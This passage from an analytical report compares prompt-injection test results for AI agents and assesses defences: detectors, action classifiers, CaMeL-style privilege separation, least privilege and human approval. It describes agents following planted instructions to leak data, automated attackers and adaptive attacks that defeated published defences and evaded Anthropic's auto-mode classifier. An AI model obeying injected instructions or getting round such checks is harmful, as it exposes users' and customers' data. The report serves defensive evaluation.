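The July figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder, a news site that reproduced Anthropic's chart. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

All three models with results in both columns did worse in September. For Opus 5, the average over 28 scenarios was 2.0%, and the average over 37 was 4.8%. If the original 28 gave the same results as before, the nine new ones must have averaged:

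(37 × 4.8% − 28 × 2.0%) / 9 ≈ 13.5%

The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 49%. Either the new scenarios were harder to defend or the new attacks were better. Either way, the July scores overstated how well the models would do in the next round.

Anthropic also changed its method for testing Claude, but this probably doesn't explain the increase in Claude's rates. In September, when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content blocked a request, an older model answered it. Anthropic found that the older model followed injections no more often on this benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose too, and the two companies describe no such change in the tests of OpenAI's models.

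The lowest attack success rates are based on very few successful attacks. Fable 5.1 and its substitute followed an injection in five of 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, five successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. A difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between models with such low rates is therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

Success rates also varied by type of task. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 4.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in computer-use scenarios, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The tool-use figure is the most relevant to the office assistant, which works through tools. It's encouraging, but it applies to a fixed list of attacks that nobody revised for Fable 5.1.

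### Success per attempt and per scenario

In Anthropic's July coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, which it had already practised on. It succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the scenarios. With a detector that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, the rates fell to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios.

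The rate per attempt estimates how likely an attack is to succeed when the attacker has only one chance, as when an agent visits a malicious web page once. The rate per scenario is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, as a stranger can by sending the office assistant 200 emails. It has to be reported with the number of attempts, since an agent that resists 200 attempts might not resist 2,000.

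The problem is also easier for a developer to fix when attacks succeed in only a few scenarios. In the July computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt as in coding, but all the successes came from one scenario. A developer could examine that scenario and perhaps remove the tool or permission that made it dangerous. This is harder to do for coding, where the successes are spread over about a third of the scenarios.

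The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added the detector to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from eight to 11. The detector is unlikely to have caused that increase, because each test had only about 35 successes and a few lucky attempts in different scenarios could account for it.

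### What changed for Opus 5 by September

Anthropic repeated the coding test in September, then ran it with a stronger version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning changed dramatically:

| Coding test of Opus 5 | Attempts, no detector | Scenarios, no detector | Attempts, with detector | Scenarios, with detector |
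|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, original Shade | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| September, original Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| September, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% doesn't mean that Opus 5 became weaker, because in September the cybersecurity filter diverted many of its coding requests to the older Opus 4.8, which gave 57% of the valid responses. In July, Opus 4.8 had followed the same attacker's injections in 7.03% of attempts. The filter, which was meant to prevent misuse, therefore sent many injection attempts to a less resistant model. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

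The stronger attacker had a far larger effect, and Anthropic reports that it succeeded against both Opus 5 and the substitute, Opus 4.8. Even if Opus 4.8 had again given 57% of the responses and followed the injection every time, Opus 5 would have had to follow it in about 79% of the remaining responses to reach 90.93% overall.

Other Claude models also did much worse against the stronger attacker:

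| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts, no detector | Scenarios, no detector | Attempts, with detector | Scenarios, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |

In the test of Fable 5.1 without the detector, Opus 4.8 took over about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks occurred in those requests, and none in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If those 2,826 had been a random sample, the true success rate for Fable 5.1 would probably be below about 0.1%. But the filter had removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, so the test didn't measure how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

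Someone using Fable 5.1 gets the combination of models, so 56.87% is the fairer measure of the product without the detector. The 2,826 failures are better evidence about Fable 5.1 itself. Both figures matter to a company choosing an agent, because a change to the filter could quickly alter the combined rate even if Fable 5.1 stayed the same.

Anthropic considers the new test highly permissive and does not expect such rates in practice. Shade trained on the scenarios it later attacked, but the original Shade had also trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% therefore came from a better attacker rather than from extra access, and July's 0.56% mainly reflected the limits of that month's attacker.

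The test is less demanding than it looks because Gray Swan trained the original Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker who could practise on the latest model might do better. Training on older models may also have given Shade an advantage whenever the filter brought in Opus 4.8.

### Operating a computer or browser

The computer-use test also uses Shade, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. In July, the detector reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.54% to 0.25% of attempts, though Shade still succeeded in one scenario. Against Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight.

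In September, Fable 5.1 followed two of 2,800 injections (0.07%), each in a different scenario. The detector made no difference. The older Opus 4.8 had resisted one of those two injections. Opus 5 followed five, all in one scenario. Anthropic does not consider the difference between two and five meaningful.

The September results also corrected an error in Gray Swan's earlier tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking", which had left extended reasoning on. In July, reasoning had seemed to make no difference to Opus 5 in computer use, where attacks succeeded 0.54% of the time with it and 0.39% supposedly without it. In the corrected test, the rates were 0.18% with reasoning and 3.57% without. Anyone who switched off reasoning to save money because of the July figures could have made their agent much easier to attack.

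For browser agents, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each scenario. It compared the model alone with "auto mode", which combines the detector with a second check on the agent's actions:

| Model, with extended reasoning | July, model alone | July, auto mode | September, model alone | September, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 0.28% | 0% |
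| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | – | 2.64% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | – | – | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | – | – |

The July test had 129 scenarios and the September test 110, so their results aren't directly comparable. In September, older models took over from Fable 5.1 in about 16% of attack attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successes. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of attempts with a substitute and 0.9% of the others.

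The zeros in the July results don't support a conclusion as broad as The Decoder's headline, which suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Mythos 5 also had a rate of zero in auto mode but followed nearly 30% of injections without it, so the safeguards must have stopped most of the attacks. Even if the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.2%.

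Anthropic says testers developed the September attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. The zero result is good evidence that auto mode stops those attacks, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who can study auto mode and revise an attack until it gets through. The coding results show how much a better attacker can matter, although they come from different scenarios and safeguards.

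### Different tests favour different models

No Claude model did best in every July test. Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Opus 5 in coding and browser use, but worse in computer use and on the IPI benchmark, where its attack success rate was 5.9% within 15 attempts. A company that looked only at the benchmark could choose the less resistant model for a browser agent.

Models can also rank differently depending on whether an attacker sends a single message or holds a longer conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking and security company Cisco, found this in general safety tests, though it did not test prompt injection specifically. The 2026 competition gave the agent only one turn, so it doesn't show which models would best withstand an attacker who can reply.

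Success rates can vary greatly between tests, even for one model. In July's IPI benchmark, a single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. In another test, OpenAI gave the same model a browsing task without an internet connection, but with access to a simulated message board containing instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is no better an estimate of everyday risk than 3.1%.

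TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injections seldom worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A low success rate for direct injection is therefore weak evidence that an agent that reads strangers' email is safe.

### Who runs the tests

Most current figures come from the companies that make the models. These companies have access to unreleased models and can test each safeguard separately, but they choose which tests to run and how to present the results. Anthropic did publish the 90.93% result for its own model, which makes it less likely that the company releases only flattering figures.

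Testing a model against the same attacker used to train it can exaggerate progress. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train GPT-6 Astra and to test it internally. In the internal test, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The two tests use different measures and attacks, which may explain part of the gap, but a model is also likely to improve most against the kind of attacker it trained with.

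Gray Swan's benchmark is a more independent check because an outside company runs it, but Gray Swan works closely with the companies it tests. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the competition paper, and the organisers gave each participating company the data on attacks against its own models. This helps companies fix weaknesses, but it could also help them do well on later benchmarks with similar attacks without improving as much against new ones.

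Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret because the models may not have equal protection. In the tests that Anthropic reports, Gray Swan reaches other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards that outsiders can't see, while Claude runs without its injection detector. Any such hidden safeguards would make Claude's lead more impressive than the figures suggest. Without them, the comparison is closer to one between models without added safeguards, though the September results for Claude still include its filters and substitute models.

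OpenAI's 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra comes from a version with safeguards enabled. Fable 5.1 did better, at 1.0%, without its injection safeguards. This supports Anthropic's claim that it leads on the benchmark, but the attacks weren't exactly the same and the two companies reported their results separately. In a fair test, an independent organisation would attack each product as customers receive it, with the same number of attempts and the same time to adapt.

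Models used to find a benchmark's attacks are at a disadvantage, because competition participants tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic warned in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results weren't directly comparable for this reason. By September, Anthropic had stopped reporting results for models that recent competitions had targeted. This makes comparisons fairer, but the remaining models are tested only against attacks designed for other models.

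### Why old benchmarks become too easy

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as companies learn to block them. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped using Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason. A near-perfect score may mean the models have become safe, or only that attackers have moved on to methods the benchmark doesn't contain.

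Dziemian and colleagues found no sign that attackers were running out of ideas during the competition. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If participants had been exhausting a small set of weaknesses, their success rate should have fallen towards the end. But the competition lasted only three weeks, and companies didn't update their models in response to the attacks.

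The plan is to repeat the benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and current models. New attacks keep the test difficult but make it harder to measure progress over time. On the July attacks, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5's rate rose to 4.8% when the benchmark changed in September, so comparing that figure with Opus 4.8's July rate would wrongly suggest that the newer model was barely better.

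### Test attackers and real attackers

Testers give attackers advantages that few criminals have. Participants in the competition could try again within seconds, and no suspicious employee would block Shade. In the browser test, Anthropic selected scenarios in which the agent always encountered the attack.

Because of these advantages, success rates in tests overestimate how often a random malicious email would succeed. The advantages are more realistic when the target is a mass-market agent, since attackers can practise on their own copy.

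Other test conditions favour the model. In the IPI benchmark, nobody revises an attack after it fails, and the harmful action is fixed in advance. A real attacker might accept any of several outcomes, such as a stolen file, a password or a fraudulent payment, and could pursue whichever is easiest. The tests also end after one task, so they miss attacks that use the agent's memory to affect later tasks.

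A company can reduce this uncertainty by testing its own agent. To test the office assistant, the company would use the assistant's actual tools and permissions, put injections in realistic customer emails, and give skilled attackers time to adapt to its safeguards. The result would still depend on those attackers, but it would apply to the system that actually receives emails from strangers.

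## Which defences reduce the risk, and what does each leave open?

Defences can be applied when a company trains the model, when the agent reads something, when the agent is about to act, or when its owner decides what it is allowed to do. Training, screening what the agent reads, and many checks on its actions depend on a model responding correctly, so they make attacks fail more often but can't stop every attack. Firm limits on an agent's access apply regardless of what the model generates, but they also prevent some useful work.

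### Training the model

Developers train a model to resist injections by attacking it, collecting the attacks that work and rewarding the model for resisting them. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as the models defending against it, so each kept facing a stronger opponent. According to the paper *PISmith* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had several times fewer failures than its predecessor on the hardest test of direct injections, with no measurable loss of general ability. Attackers still had a 27.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's September benchmark.

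*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that training an agent on more attacks can leave it easier to hijack than training it on fewer. The researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

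The researchers then trained copies of each model on each tool's injections. Some copies learned by imitation, repeating recorded correct actions. Others learned by reinforcement, earning a reward for completing the user's task without the attacker's. The test used 40 new scenarios and three attacks that the models had not met in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it:

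| Model and training method | Attack success, RL-Hammer data | Attack success, PISmith data | Tasks completed, RL-Hammer data | Tasks completed, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

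PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Only the top row shows a large difference, 19 scenarios against 11. The others differ by one or two scenarios out of 40, which could easily be chance. The experiment shows that a bigger collection can be worse, but not that it usually is or that training backfires. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the team chose the 40 scenarios because simple attacks had already worked in them against an untrained Qwen3-4B, so every trained version of that model had improved.

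He, Wang and colleagues suspect that the two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, kept reusing a few tricks. Both are rewarded for variety, but the reward measures differences in wording, so a tool can earn it by rephrasing the same trick. To test this, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack and combined the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from another source. The score for RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's score stopped improving early in training.

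Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for new strategies:

reward = s × (1 − E)

s is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise, and E measures the extent to which known strategies explain the attack, so rewording an old attack earns almost no reward. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 scenarios. The model that revised the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger attacker might do better.

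The table also shows that training can make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of them before imitation training and about 16% after. An agent can learn to give up whenever its data looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished. PIPETTE avoided this drop on Qwen3-4B, which completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks before training and 64.95% after.

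### Screening what the agent reads

A screening tool examines retrieved content before it enters the context. How it handles suspected injections matters as much as whether it detects them. Zorz describes PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email it flags. If someone added an injection to a genuine complaint, the office assistant would be safe but the customer would get no answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gentler method, in which a detector called a probe scans each tool result. If the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to the context to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request. The agent can still use the rest of the email, but its safety depends on the model following the warning.

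Anthropic's tests of its browser extension show how much the quality of screening matters. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, the extension's original safeguards only reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 8.0% to 7.6%. The rate fell to 1.4% after Anthropic improved both the detectors and the way the model responds to a detection, but Anthropic still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

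A detector needs a very low false-alarm rate, or it will interrupt too much legitimate work. It also needs retraining as attacks change. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) consider many existing detectors inadequate on both counts.

Adaptive attackers are a problem for both trained models and detectors. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 of the published jailbreak and prompt injection defences they tested. Their attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Stopping every attack in a fixed set is therefore very weak evidence that a defence will stop attackers who can study it. The team tested each defence in isolation and used ample computing power, so the result doesn't show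 that ordinary criminals could defeat several defences at once.

### Checking what the agent is about to do

Even if an injection persuades the agent, something else can stop the resulting tool call. Anthropic's auto mode pairs the probe on incoming data with a classifier on outgoing actions. It runs in Claude Code, but a version for the office assistant would work like this:

1. The assistant retrieves a stranger's email, and the probe adds a warning if the text looks like an injection.
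2. The assistant generates a tool call. Fixed rules let through calls that can't change anything, such as a file search.
3. A fast classifier examines any riskier call and decides whether to block it, erring on the side of blocking.
4. If the fast classifier objects, a slower check reasons about the same call and makes the final decision.
5. If the slower check also objects, the assistant learns why and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

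The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the retrieved content nor the agent's explanations. Instructions in a stranger's email therefore can't sway the classifier, and neither can a compromised agent's justifications for its actions. For example, emailing out the whole customer list would look wrong for the request "answer this week's complaints", whatever had prompted the agent to do it.

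Leaving out the retrieved content also prevents the classifier from checking where a value came from. If the assistant is about to send a replacement to a new address, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the request came from the customer or from a stranger posing as the customer.

The slower check trades some safety for fewer interruptions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the fast classifier alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%. The full system also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

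Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic had never received, which suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to familiar attacks.

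Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models. No attack succeeded in auto mode. But even without any safeguards, the models followed only 0.09% of the injections, or roughly two in 2,160, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. OpenAI's Codex provides better evidence that automatic review helps, because its review mode cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

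Within weeks, the researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, with similar results for two variants. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each step of the attack looked reasonable by itself. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the risk wasn't zero, even though no attack had succeeded in a fixed test. Willison (2026) had already asked for more independent confirmation and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

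Written rules can replace some of the classifier's judgement. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives rules for each task from the user's request before the agent uses any tool, and the user confirms them. It then compares every tool call with lists of permitted and forbidden commands, files and network addresses, and asks the user about anything on neither list. An injection can't change the rules because ClawGuard sets them before the agent reads it.

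On three benchmarks of injections in retrieved content, ClawGuard stopped every attack, but the models had already resisted at least 92.78% without it. Attacks through skills and tool descriptions are a harder test:

| Benchmark | Attacks stopped without ClawGuard | Attacks stopped with ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| SkillInject (malicious skills) | 56.67% | 86.67% |
| MCPTox (poisoned tool descriptions) | 62.10% | 89.50% |
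| MCPSecurityBench (attacks through MCP) | 75.86% | 94.21% |

Rules that limit which tools an agent can use and where it can send data are weaker against attacks that alter a permitted call. Rules that allow the office assistant to query the database and reply to the complainant may also allow a reply that contains more information than it should.

A check can also run in the operating system, beneath the agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which monitors what programs do, such as opening files and connecting to servers, and compares it with the user's request. Argus stops only the offending program, so the agent can try another way to complete the task. Depending on the model, it stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks while agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness.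 Argus needs no changes to the agent, but it is less suited to the office assistant than to agents that run commands, because the assistant's harmful emails would leave through the same mail service as its legitimate ones.

### Letting untrusted text fill in values but not choose actions

All these checks start from an agent that an injection may already have taken over. Another approach is to redesign the agent so that the model choosing its actions never reads the stranger's email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on a design by Willison with two models. A privileged model chooses actions but reads no untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to answer yesterday's complaint about a late delivery:

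1. The privileged model receives only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the complaint, extracts the order number, looks up the order, and drafts and sends a reply.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and gives it to the quarantined model, which returns an order number.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call it applies the company's policies, such as a rule that an order's details may go only to the address on that order.

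An injection in the email can change the order number or the wording of the reply, but it can't add a step, because the program was complete before either model could read the email. The policies have to stop attacks that change those values. If the stranger gives another customer's order number, the program will look up that order, and only the rule about addresses prevents a leak.

An industry brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), describes CaMeL's guarantee as deterministic. The guarantee comes from rules that the interpreter enforces, not from a model recognising an attack. CaMeL can also catch leaks that a simple network restriction would miss, because it checks where the data in each call came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a company's firewall permits email, stolen data can leave in a plausible message.

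CaMeL makes an agent less flexible. If the employee says only "deal with the complaints", the privileged model can't choose between a refund, a replacement and an explanation for each customer without access to the emails' contents. Zhao and colleagues call CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents, which choose their tool calls as they go. Kashyap and colleagues add that a company can't attach CaMeL to an existing agent without rebuilding the software that directs it. The guarantee also depends on sound engineering. CaMeL's programs use restricted Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

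Type-directed privilege separation, the method of Jacob and colleagues, restores some of this flexibility. The quarantined model may pass information to the privileged model, but only as numbers, true-or-false values or choices from a fixed list. For the office assistant, it could pass on the order number, the type of complaint (late, damaged or missing) and whether the customer wants a refund. The privileged model can then decide what to do next, but the stranger cannot send it a sentence. Lists of these values have a maximum length, so nobody can encode a long message as a series of numbers.

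Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without this protection and tested each with a prompt injection:

| Agent | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

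The scheduling agent is most like the office assistant. It arranges meetings by email and can read its user's calendar, and the attacker tried to get it to reveal private events. With protection, the model in charge of the calendar received only a list of proposed times. This didn't make the agent less useful, because the task requires only a time slot.

A bug report is different because much of its value lies in the explanation. Reducing it to a category and some line numbers cut the agent's successful repairs by about a third. Complaints are probably somewhere in between. An order number and a category are enough to handle a late parcel, but not an unusual dispute.

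The zeros in the table don't cover deception. A false review can still earn a high score, and a stranger can still falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, which would lead the privileged model to choose the wrong permitted option. Developers also have to work out which values each task needs, which took Jacob and colleagues considerable testing for the bug-fixing agent. Neither design stops a malicious employee, since both treat the user's request as trustworthy.

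### Limiting what the agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. It works against both jailbreaks and injections, because an assistant that can retrieve only one order at a time can't send out the whole customer list, whoever asks for it. It is hard to apply because an agent's needs change from step to step. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting a permission when a task needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day.

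**Sandboxing** keeps the damage from an injection inside a closed environment, though the injection can still take over the agent. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer requires an exception to the isolation. The office assistant needs several such exceptions to do its job.

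**Restrictions on outgoing connections** make it harder to send stolen data to an attacker. The company could allow the assistant to write only to addresses already on an order. Some developers also stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't publicly indexed, since an attacker can have an agent put stolen data into a made-up address. These restrictions don't prevent other kinds of damage, and they fail if the attacker can read data sent to a permitted destination, such as the address on a real order the attacker placed.

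Meta's *Practical AI agent security* turns such limits into a test called the Agents Rule of Two. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* lists them as processing untrusted inputs, accessing sensitive systems, and changing state externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

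The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it covers changes of state, such as deleting a record, as well as data theft. The office assistant has all three properties, so it would need an employee to approve its emails. The company could instead split the work between one agent that reads strangers' emails and another that can use the database and send replies. But an injection could still reach the second agent if the first passed it free text.

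An agent that follows the rule can still do harm, for example by sending fraudulent messages without access to private data. Evoke Security (2025) notes that Meta itself warns against treating the rule as a "finish line".

### Why people approve too readily

Human approval is the usual fallback when an agent needs more access than is safe. It works only if people read what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless.

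An experiment provides stronger evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them it was about approvals. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

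Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, but it also blocked 800 that they approved. Combining auto mode with the testers' review would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The commands were obviously dangerous, so the 89% is weak evidence about a well-disguised injection. Still, the gap is large enough that these objections probably don't reverse the result. Willison, who doubts some of Anthropic's broader claims, accepts that people tire of confirming actions.

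If one permission request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves them all without reading is right 99.9% of the time and finishes sooner. Each request interrupts other work, and a developer may face hundreds in a day. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may create only the "illusion of oversight".

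Asking users to approve fewer, more important decisions may work better. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though many of those rejections probably concern quality, not safety. An employee who had to approve every reply from the office assistant would soon stop reading them. If the assistant asked only about messages to new addresses, or messages containing more than one customer's details, the employee would get fewer requests, each more worth reading. For high-stakes changes to working systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

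### Official guidance and the gaps in testing

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that uses prompt injection to make an email-monitoring agent download malware. The Centre summarises the advice as introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks, with strict privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. The agencies also advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data (reported in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*) and want people to approve high-impact actions (reported in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber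 agency guidance*).

By this standard, the office assistant is doubtful because it combines customer records with email from strangers. A cautious company would begin with an assistant that sorts complaints and drafts replies without access to the database. The Frontier Model Forum is less restrictive. It recommends several layers of defence and leaves companies to weigh security against usefulness. But it agrees that companies shouldn't rely on detection alone, and it favours firm limits enforced outside the model, which no text in the context can override.

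Neither approach has much direct testing behind it. In the 98 sources they reviewed, Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard that a source proposed or tested against it. Only 278 of these (42.1%) had a direct assessment:

| Protection in the pairings with a direct assessment | Pairings |
|---|---|
| Strong: little of the attack's success remained | 32 |
| Partial: a useful reduction with important gaps | 107 |
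| Limited: weak, indirect or easily broken | 139 |

The other 382 pairings had no evaluation against the specific attack, which doesn't mean the safeguards fail. The table may also make defences look worse than they are, because some of the assessments come from papers that introduced a new attack and tested it on existing safeguards, and researchers have a reason to publish attacks that get through. But "strong" applies only under the conditions of each test, and Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence that tests well can quickly fail when the attacker adapts.

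Research also concentrates on the early stages of an attack. Of the 452 safeguards in the review, 247 aim to prevent attacks and 141 to detect them. Another 48 contain the damage, 14 remove or repair what the attack has altered, and only two deal with recovery, such as revoking credentials and notifying the people affected. If the office assistant sent out the customer list, its owner would find plenty of published advice on email filters but very little on tracing which notes, records and other agents the injection had reached.
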